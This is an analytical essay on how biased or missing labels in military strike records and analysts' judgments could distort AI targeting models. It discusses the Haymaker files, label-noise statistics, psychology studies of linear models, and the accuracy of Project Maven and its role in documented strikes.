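After a strike, staff must decide how to record the dead whom nobody has identified. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* drew on leaked files from Haymaker, an American special operations campaign in northeastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. Over five months, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom staff labelled "enemy killed in action", but hit only 19 intended targets. The intelligence source who leaked the files said that staff used this label for any man of military age unless evidence proved he was not an enemy fighter.

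The files do not show how many of the dead were civilians, and this account of the labelling rule comes from one anonymous person. But a May 2012 New York Times report, quoted in *Sex and Drone Strikes*, described a similar rule, under which the government counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

The American government denies that it counts all military-aged males near a target as combatants. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the denial in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). According to the summary, when officials lack enough evidence that a person killed was a combatant, they include the death in their estimated range of non-combatant deaths. Analysts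 draw on video, informants, intercepted communications and local officials' accounts.

ODNI used this method to count between 64 and 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015. Outside organisations' estimates ranged from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. ODNI attributed the difference to intelligence that outsiders lack and to misinformation spread by armed groups. The U.S. Government's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) repeated the denial and reported no discrepancies with credible outside reports for that year.

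Both summaries exclude Afghanistan, where Haymaker took place, as well as Iraq and Syria. The leaked and official accounts therefore cover different strikes, and both could be correct.

The official total is still hard to explain. Savage (2016), in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, noted that two well-known strikes seemed to account for the entire low estimate of 64. One was believed to have killed 41 Bedouins in Yemen, and the other killed at least 26 people in Pakistan, most of them thought to be villagers. Savage wondered whether the military had left out the Bedouins because they sold food to the militants camped next to them. The Pentagon replied that people who only provide services to an armed group count as non-combatants, even if they are inside the target. Savage accepted that his theory appeared to be wrong.

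Evidence from Somalia tends to support the leaked account. US Africa Command announced that a strike in August 2018 had killed four "terrorists". Assessors judged only two of the four men to be armed and linked three to the armed group al-Shabaab through unspecified "circumstantial factors", according to an internal assessment obtained by The Intercept. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa until 2017, said the military considered any military-aged male a legitimate target if it saw him with suspected al-Shabaab members in a place it classed as supportive of the group. Africa Command disputed this but would not say what standard it used.

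The default label could affect a training set more than any single mistake. Under the rule in the leaked account, an engineer who used the Haymaker records would have 155 examples of enemies, at most 19 of whom were people the force had set out to find. Under ODNI's rule, everyone without sufficient evidence against them would be labelled a non-combatant. The engineer could also mark those people "unknown" and leave them out. The footage would be the same in each case, but a model trained under the first rule could classify a man as hostile just because he was near a target. If the engineer combined records from several campaigns, the same label could mean different things in different rows.

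### A model that fits the record perfectly

If a force under-records civilian harm, a model trained on its records will underestimate the risk. Suppose the force carries out 1,000 strikes and 200 of them harm civilians, the rate Khan and Gopal found in their survey. If it records harm as rarely as the coalition did, it will label only about six of these strikes "civilian harm". A model that fits the record perfectly will then predict an average risk of 0.6%, when the true risk is 20%.

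Records held back for testing have the same gap, so a model that always predicted "no civilian harm" would match 99.4% of them but be wrong about one strike in five.

If staff missed the same share of harm in every kind of strike, the model's predictions would be much too low but in the right order, and multiplying them all by about 31 would correct them. Suppose instead that half the strikes are type A, such as attacks on vehicles on open roads, where the bodies are visible on camera. The other half are type B, such as attacks on houses, where the roof hides the bodies. Staff record a tenth of the harm from type A and a hundredth from type B.

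| | Strikes | Harmed civilians | Recorded as harmful | True risk | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 1% |
| Type B | 500 | 150 | 1.5 | 30% | 0.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 6.5 | 20% | 0.65% |

The risk the model learns is the true risk multiplied by the chance that staff record the harm. The model therefore rates type A as more than three times as risky as type B, when type B is actually three times as risky as type A. A commander who used these scores to choose between hitting a man in his car (type A) and hitting him at home (type B) would choose the home. Multiplying both predictions by 31 would give 31% for type A and 9% for type B, which is still the wrong order. Correcting the ranking would require surveys on the ground after both types of strike to find out how much harm staff miss in each.

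These recording rates are made up, but a difference in this direction is plausible. Khan found that people who did not appear in overhead footage before a strike often did not appear in it afterwards either, and that the footage was often too short to show rescuers carrying survivors out of a collapsed building.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Better record-keeping could fix much of this, but some facts are missing because of the decision itself. A court that releases a defendant before trial can find out whether he then commits a crime, but if it keeps him in jail, it never learns what he would have done. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, or missing outcomes, in which the result can be observed only for cases decided one way.

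Military records usually don't connect a commander's decision not to strike someone with what that person did next. He may have gone home or planted a bomb, but the file records only that he was not struck. As with targets below the planners' cut line, that isn't evidence that he was harmless.

A strike can destroy evidence about the person it kills, whereas a court at least learns something about the people it releases. The dead man cannot be questioned, and his phone and papers may burn. In one Haymaker strike, a drone crew fired on a man they believed was Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander. The Intercept found that the strike summary counted one enemy killed but listed confirmation that he was Munib as "pending". Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the day before, so it is unclear whom the drone hit.

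Sometimes an error in a strike record is discovered only because the target survives. In April 2016 the US military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for Islamic State, in a strike on a house in Mosul. Months later he was arrested after crossing from Syria into Turkey. The Pentagon said the strike had killed four civilians.

Suppose analysts watch 100 men, 30 of them fighters, and the force strikes 20 of the men, including 12 fighters. If an engineer labels the 20 men "hostile" and the other 80 "not hostile", the labels will be wrong for the eight civilians the force struck and the 18 fighters it did not. A model trained on these labels would learn whom the force tends to strike.

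An armed force cannot test its judgments by striking people it believes to be harmless, the way a bank can test its own by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. But an armed force can sometimes hold fire and keep watching, or capture people instead of killing them. During the five months in which Haymaker's airstrikes killed 155 people, 27 ground raids captured 61 and reportedly killed two. Interrogators could question the captives and compare their answers with other evidence, so the labels for captives could be much more accurate than those for the dead.

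A table in the Haymaker files gave the raids a success rate of 48% and the airstrikes 70%, apparently by dividing the number of intended targets captured or killed by the number of missions. A model trained on that measure would favour airstrikes, because the measure leaves out everyone else the strikes killed. If the model were trained only on the captives instead, it would learn about people in places that troops could reach, and might do badly on people the force could watch only from the air.

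## What a model learns from mistaken labels

Wrong labels do not always produce a worse model. A model may copy its labellers' errors, drop some of them, or make them more common. The result depends mainly on whether the errors follow a pattern in the information the model receives.

### Models that beat the people they copy

The strongest case for learning from human decisions comes from psychology. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist rated the same 861 patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire.

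For each psychologist, Goldberg built a linear model, which multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to match the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' diagnoses. When he compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The gain was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, rose from 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for the models. Even models built from only a tenth of the patients and tested on the rest were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

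The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a linear model always gives the same answer. In exchange, the model loses any skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as spotting a telling combination of scores. Goldberg put the trade-off into an equation, in which "accuracy" means correlation with the diagnosis:

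model's accuracy − judge's accuracy = *G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ measures how well the best linear model predicts the diagnosis, *R*ₛ how well a linear model predicts the judge's ratings, and *G* how closely those two models agree. *C* measures the judge's extra skill, which is how closely his departures from the linear model of his ratings match the part of the diagnosis that the best linear model leaves unexplained. For the typical psychologist, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77, *G* 0.68 and *C* 0.08. Dropping the unpredictable part of his ratings therefore raised the correlation with the diagnosis by about 0.07, and losing his extra skill lowered it by about 0.05.

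Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. If an armed force can have many analysts label the same footage separately, it might gain more from averaging their labels than from modelling one analyst. It could not easily pick out its best analyst instead, because the psychologists whose ratings were most predictable were no more accurate than the others.

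*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brings together five comparisons of this kind. Dawes and a colleague had added models that weighted every fact equally and models with random weights, in which they fixed only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The figures are correlations with the true answer.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
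|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as those models, and equal weights did better. The models' success therefore cannot have come from how precisely the experts weighed the facts. It required only a list of relevant facts and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study he described, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated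 how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of experts' judgments are more accurate than the experts. In a 1976 study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, while models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. After a reanalysis rescaled the firms' financial ratios, most of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled.

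None of this helps if the experts are wrong about which way a piece of information points. Goldberg quoted a warning from two psychologists, Cronbach and Gleser, that when judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too. If analysts all wrongly treat frequent stops as a sign of danger, a model of the analysts will do so every time.

### Random errors

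Inconsistency is one source of random label error, and some simple algebra shows why a model can get past it. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people with certain recorded characteristics are hostile, and that mistakes flip each label with the same probability *r*, whoever the person is. Someone ends up with the label "hostile" either because he is hostile and the label is correct, or because he is not and the label has flipped:

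P(labelled hostile) = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = (1 − 2*r*)*p* + *r*

When *p* is one half, the chance of a "hostile" label is also one half, whatever *r* is. If *r* is below one half, 1 − 2*r* is positive, so the chance of a "hostile" label rises with *p* and is above 50% exactly when *p* is. For example, if *r* is 20%, a group that is 70% hostile gets "hostile" labels 62% of the time, and a group that is 30% hostile gets them 38% of the time. With enough examples, a model that predicts the most common label for each group will make the same predictions as one trained on perfect labels.

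Mistaken labels slow learning. They pull each group's share of "hostile" labels towards 50%, so it takes more examples to tell whether that share is above or below 50%. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*r*)², where *r* is the error rate. Compared with error-free labels, that is about three times as many examples when *r* is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

Random errors also distort scores. At an *r* of 20%, a group with no fighters would score 20%, and a group of only fighters would score 80%. A commander who set the threshold at 90% would never get a positive finding. Engineers who know *r* can recover the true figure by subtracting *r* from the score and dividing the result by 1 − 2*r*, but to find *r* they must first check a sample of labels against better evidence.

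When hostile people are rare, even a low rate of random error can make most of the "hostile" labels wrong. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, an average of 68 vehicles will be labelled hostile, and 49 of those will be civilian. A model can still sort the vehicles correctly if its inputs separate the two kinds, because only 5% of civilian vehicles carry the wrong label. But a flexible model with too few examples may memorise the 49 mistakes.

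Random error in the test labels makes a model look worse than it is. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model will agree with only 80% of them.

### Errors that follow a pattern

In Kabul, analysts mistook containers of water for explosives. Suppose analysts often make this kind of mistake. Of 100 people carrying a container, 20 are hostile. The analysts flag all 20 and half of the other 80, so 40 of the 60 people they flag are innocent.

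An engineer now trains a model on these labels, and its only input about each person is that he is carrying a container. The analysts labeled most of these people "hostile", so a model that predicts the most common label flags all 100. Of these, 80 are innocent, twice as many innocent people as the analysts flagged. The model agrees with 60% of the analysts' labels but is right about only 20% of the people. More data would not help, because the analysts would mark 600 of 1,000 such people as hostile, and "hostile" would still be the most common label.

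This result depends on the analysts marking more than 30 of the 80 innocent people as hostile, so that more than half of all the labels are "hostile". If they marked only 20, there would be 40 "hostile" labels and 60 others, and the model would flag nobody. It would miss all 20 fighters but be right about 80% of the people instead of 20%, while its agreement with the labels would still be 60%.

The result also depends on the model being unable to tell the 100 people apart. Suppose the 60 people the analysts marked were all out after dark and the other 40 were not, and only the 20 fighters had visited a weapons store.

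| What the model receives | People flagged | Innocent people flagged | The analysts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container only | 100 | 80 | Enlarged |
| Container and time of day | 60 | 40 | Copied |
| Container and visits to the weapons store | 20 | 0 | Removed |

The last row holds only if the analysts wrongly marked slightly fewer than half of the 80, because the two labels tie at exactly half. A model given both extra facts would still flag about 60 people, because darkness matches the labels perfectly and visits to the store do not. Adding good information therefore may not correct a bias if the model can also use whatever misled the analysts.

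A model that gave a score instead of a yes or no would avoid the doubling. It would score everyone with a container at 60%, and a commander with a threshold of 70% would flag none of them. But the true risk is 20%, so anyone who read the score as the actual risk would think these people three times as dangerous as they are.

A higher threshold can compensate only if the analysts make mistakes at the same rates for every group. If *a* is the share of innocent people they mark as hostile and *b* is the share of hostile people they miss, the chance of a "hostile" label in a group where a share *p* is hostile is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. When *a* and *b* are the same for every group and add up to less than one, more dangerous groups still get higher scores. In the container example, *a* is one half and *b* is zero. If the analysts also label 100 people without containers, 30 of them hostile,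 and make no mistakes, the model scores that group at 30%. It therefore ranks them below the people with containers, who are actually less dangerous. Any threshold low enough to flag the more dangerous group would also flag everyone with a container.

Testing against more of the same labels would not reveal the problem. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, point out that the usual measures of a model's quality depend on reliable labels, and that labels are often unreliable. They recommend judging a model against both its data set and the situation in which people will use it. They also suggest treating bias as diagnostic evidence. If a model gives high scores to everyone carrying a container, the analysts may have a habit they had not noticed.

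### A program that copied a selection panel

A documented case of copied bias occurred at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a computer program that chose which applicants to interview. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to save work and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He analysed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it was making all the initial selections.

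The program gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to the Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

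*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses the case as an example of biased training data. Franglen wrote and adjusted the program's rules himself, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he had the same goal as an engineer who trains a model on past decisions. His 90–95% figure measured the program's agreement with the panel, including its agreement with the panel's discriminatory decisions.

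Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only reproduced bias that already existed. That may be a little generous to the program, because a biased but inconsistent assessor would sometimes have let a good candidate through, and the program removed inconsistency by design. Consistency made the psychologists' models more accurate, but it can also make discrimination harder to escape.

Outsiders would not have guessed the problem from the school's results. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and its record was better than that of most London medical schools. Two of the school's senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission in December 1986. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did had not reported the bias.

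### Training on outcomes instead of decisions

A model can avoid copying a decision-maker if it learns from what happened after each decision instead of from the decision itself. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried this with bail, using records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court if released, with labels that recorded what released defendants did.

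In one simulation, following the model's ranking would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court. These figures are partly estimates, because the outcomes for jailed defendants are missing. The researchers checked their results by comparing strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases more or less by chance.

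They also built a model of the judges' decisions, as the psychologists had done decades earlier, and found that it too beat the judges. The things that made judges depart from their usual practice, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, seem to have added more noise than insight.

An outcome can still be the wrong label if it measures something other than what the model is meant to predict. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used health-care algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest needs. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and the algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients, fewer of whom got the support they needed. Even if the cost records were accurate, the labels would have been systematically wrong about need. Arrest records have a similar weakness as a measure of crime,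 because they partly reflect whom the police chose to stop.

Correct labels can also mislead a model if the sample is lopsided. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. They will record more crime there than elsewhere, and a model trained on their records will learn that immigrants are more likely to offend, even if every label is true. The same could happen with a model trained on the records of an armed force that flew most of its drones over one district.

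### How the question changes the label

Labels also depend on what the labellers think they are doing. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high skin exposure or a large dog. For each code they collected 2,000 images or pieces of text and had 20 people label every item in each of two ways.

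One group described each item by ticking which of the three features it had, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person had ticked any feature. The other group read the code and said directly whether the item broke it. The two methods should in principle agree, since an item broke the code if it had any of the features and not otherwise.

The descriptions produced more violations in all four settings. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs, but it was much larger for some borderline items. Telling the describers about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

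Balagopalan and colleagues tested models trained on each set of labels against people's direct judgments. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and, like the labels they learned from, more likely to call an acceptable item a violation. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as models do when 20–40% of the training labels are made random or 50–95% of the data is thrown away.

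"Less accurate" here means less like the direct human judgments, which served as the standard. Nobody can say for certain whether a particular dog is "large". The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when their answer could count against someone, whereas a wrong description is only a factual error. They recruited their labellers through one online platform, and experts might behave differently. In MIT's news release, *Study*, senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi described the result as worse than the familiar problem of biased labels, because the models did not even reproduce the biased judgments.

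The finding casts doubt on a common remedy for bias in analysts' verdicts, which is to ask annotators only for facts and let software apply the rule. In the labelling experiment, a fixed rule turned every doubtful feature into a violation. The biopsy study offers some support for the remedy, since the doctors' coded features were more useful than their verdicts, but its statistical model used the patients' actual survival to learn how to combine those features.

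### Which results apply to war

The advantage the psychologists found probably carries over best to judgments made from a few reliable measurements, such as identifying an aircraft from its height, speed and transponder code. The Vincennes's combat system correctly recorded a plane as climbing, but the crew misread it as diving. If most crews read such tracks correctly, a model trained on their identifications would probably not reproduce the occasional misreading made under stress.

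The psychologists were given 11 finished scores, so they had nothing to misperceive. The analysts in the Kabul case first had to decide what the drone footage showed, and they went wrong mostly at that step. "Explosives", "ISIS-K compound" and "erratic route" were mistakes or guesses before anyone combined them into a verdict. A model that combined them more consistently than the analysts did would have reached the same wrong answer more reliably.

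Averaging is also harder in war. It worked for the 29 psychologists because their lapses were largely independent and cancelled out. Members of a strike team talk to each other, and in Kabul one interpretation became the basis for the next. Ten analysts who have all heard that the car left an enemy compound do not provide ten independent labels. Averaging would help much only if they labeled the footage separately, without hearing the team's running commentary.

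The proportions also differ. Just under half of the psychiatric patients were psychotic, so similar numbers of patients could be mislabelled in either direction. Fighters are usually a small minority of the people a drone films, so even a slight tendency to mistake ordinary behaviour for a threat can produce more wrong "hostile" labels than right ones. If those mistakes tend to occur when something visible is present, such as a container, the model will learn to repeat them.

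The bail study shows how much a model can gain from recorded outcomes, but armed forces have far fewer of these than courts do. Their engineers are therefore more likely to use analysts' judgments instead, and have fewer outcomes to check those judgments against.

Military annotators, like the online workers in the labelling experiment, will probably label differently when asked to judge than when asked to describe, but the difference may run in the opposite direction. The online workers were more lenient when they judged directly, perhaps because they did not want to penalise someone unfairly. An analyst who expects a car bomb may be more afraid of missing it than of harming a stranger, and could be harsher when asked "Is this man a threat?" than when asked "What is he carrying?" An armed force could test this by showing the same footage to two groups of analysts and asking each group one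 of the questions. Until it does, it has little reason to assume that labels collected for describing footage will work for threat assessment.

Errors in military models are also harder to put right. After the investigation, St George's offered places to three applicants it had turned down and tried to contact others who might have suffered. Its applicants were alive, and it had their names and addresses. People whom a military model wrongly marks as hostile may be killed, or may never learn that it scored them. St George's lecturers were also able to find out what the program did, which would be harder with a neural network trained on footage because it has no readable line of code that subtracts points for a surname.

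## Project Maven and Raven Sentry

Project Maven, an American programme, used image-recognition models that learned from pictures in which people had marked and named objects. Raven Sentry, another American programme, warned of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and learned from records of past attacks.

### Who drew the boxes

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast about the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot.

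Maven's first models used computer vision, which finds and names objects in images. People labeled the training data by drawing boxes around objects in video frames and naming each one, for example "vehicle". The trained models then drew and named their own boxes and gave each one a score.

Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Other early images came from wide-area motion imagery. Google, then a Maven contractor, sent these images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, in October 2017, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). CrowdFlower split the labelling into small tasks for online workers. Websites of this type paid as little as $1 an hour. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects, while engineers improved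 the instructions. A Figure Eight account executive said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

Workers who didn't know that the pictures came from a war had no reason to expect a car bomb in them, so they probably avoided the confirmation bias of the Kabul strike team. They may also have failed to recognise local types of vehicle or building, and if most of them made the same mistake, the model would learn it. In the labelling that the emails describe, workers identified kinds of object and did not judge who was an enemy.

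Much less is public about who labelled the drone video from Somalia. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so outsiders cannot easily find out what instructions the labellers had or how often anyone checked their work.

The Maven team also needed the right images to label. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the team tried to build a submarine detector, they found that the Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting planes wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy eventually agreed to supply the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys and port cameras.

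### From a box to a strike

At first, most users saw Maven's detections in whatever software they already used to watch drone video. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built a dedicated platform called Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select one, compare available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Language models now help with some of the later steps.

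CSIS stresses that analysts remain responsible for checking the labels and that the platform makes this quick. But analysts may not always check carefully. Kraus quotes an officer from the book who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

A yellow box around a truck is evidence only that a truck is there. Before firing, someone still has to judge whether the people in it are hostile, and that judgment can go wrong in all the ways the inquiries found.

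### How accurate Maven was

*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), a book extract, reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve them and to teach troops to use them. The military first used Maven in a live war in Somalia, in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the war there was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

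The early results were poor. Algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

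Most published accuracy figures come from Manson's book, through reviews and news reports. One of these is Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation. Military Times gives a direct comparison with human analysts, based on Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| Conditions | Result | Reported by |
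|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30% accuracy, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, against green jungle | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts | Military Times |
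| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Below 30% correct | Military Times |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival in 2022 | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The percentages may not all measure the same thing. "60% correct" could mean that 40% of the boxes were wrong or that the model missed 40% of the objects. The Ukrainian figure of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre is easier to picture, since it would mean 1,000 incorrect detections in a square ten kilometres on each side.

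Maven's advantage was speed. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the picture. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second.

All these figures are now dated, and none covers Maven's performance in the 2026 war with Iran, including the strike on a school in Minab. The newer figures measure speed and staffing. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If the share of mistaken targets stayed the same, striking ten times as many targets would produce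 ten times as many mistakes.

### Right labels, wrong angle

The drop in performance between Afghanistan and the Philippines could have happened even if every label was correct, because the models were trained on people against dusty yellow ground and their training data included few people in front of jungle. In Ukraine, Maven had the same trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The team gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

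The US Air Force ran into the problem with a separate, experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, when its data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* quotes Simpson's estimate that the algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in this second test.

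The 90% in the headline was the algorithm's own confidence score. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said in remarks quoted by Fudzilla. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. A model calculates its score from patterns in its training examples, so the score may not drop when the camera angle is new. An officer who accepted only detections scored above 80% could have let most of the mistakes through.

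The researcher Missy Cummings explained that such brittleness arises when developers have too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. Driverless-car developers can film more, but a military may have plenty of overhead footage and very little of anything else, because other views were not useful on the battlefield. Testing the model on footage from a place or sensor absent from the training data would reveal this gap, but checking the labels would not.

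### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

The vehicle was a van carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off his right hand.

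Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it was people who judged, on thin evidence, that the men inside were enemies. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined the military's civilian casualty assessment, which NPR had obtained through a lawsuit. The assessors concluded that the men were a threat because they ignored warning shots. But an aircraft had fired those shots only about 15 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

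Other parts of the file resemble the Kabul case. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the assessors could not establish what had exploded. An early report that someone in the van had fired on the helicopters turned out to be wrong. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex of any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record of one. The assessors doubted the accounts of Barakat and the families but apparently contacted none of them. The military judged the claim of civilian harm not credible and has not released the results of a second review.

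How much Maven contributed is uncertain. Without it, the van might have passed unnoticed, or the troops a few hundred metres up the road might have seen it anyway. NPR's account does not mention Maven, whose part in the raid became public only in 2026. Until then, people who questioned the strike had no reason to ask about the software. An engineer who used the military's finding as a label would count the van as an enemy vehicle and the detection as a success.

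### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also compared reported American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
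| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that change could easily be due to chance.

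Other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

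The dates also make the comparison harder. About eight months of the "before" period came after Trump's order, and the "after" period includes the time when troops had disconnected Maven. A better test would divide the strikes into three periods, with breaks in March and December 2017. A jump in harm per strike in March would point to the rules, while a jump only after troops started using the software would point more towards Maven. The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions about AI's role nearly impossible.

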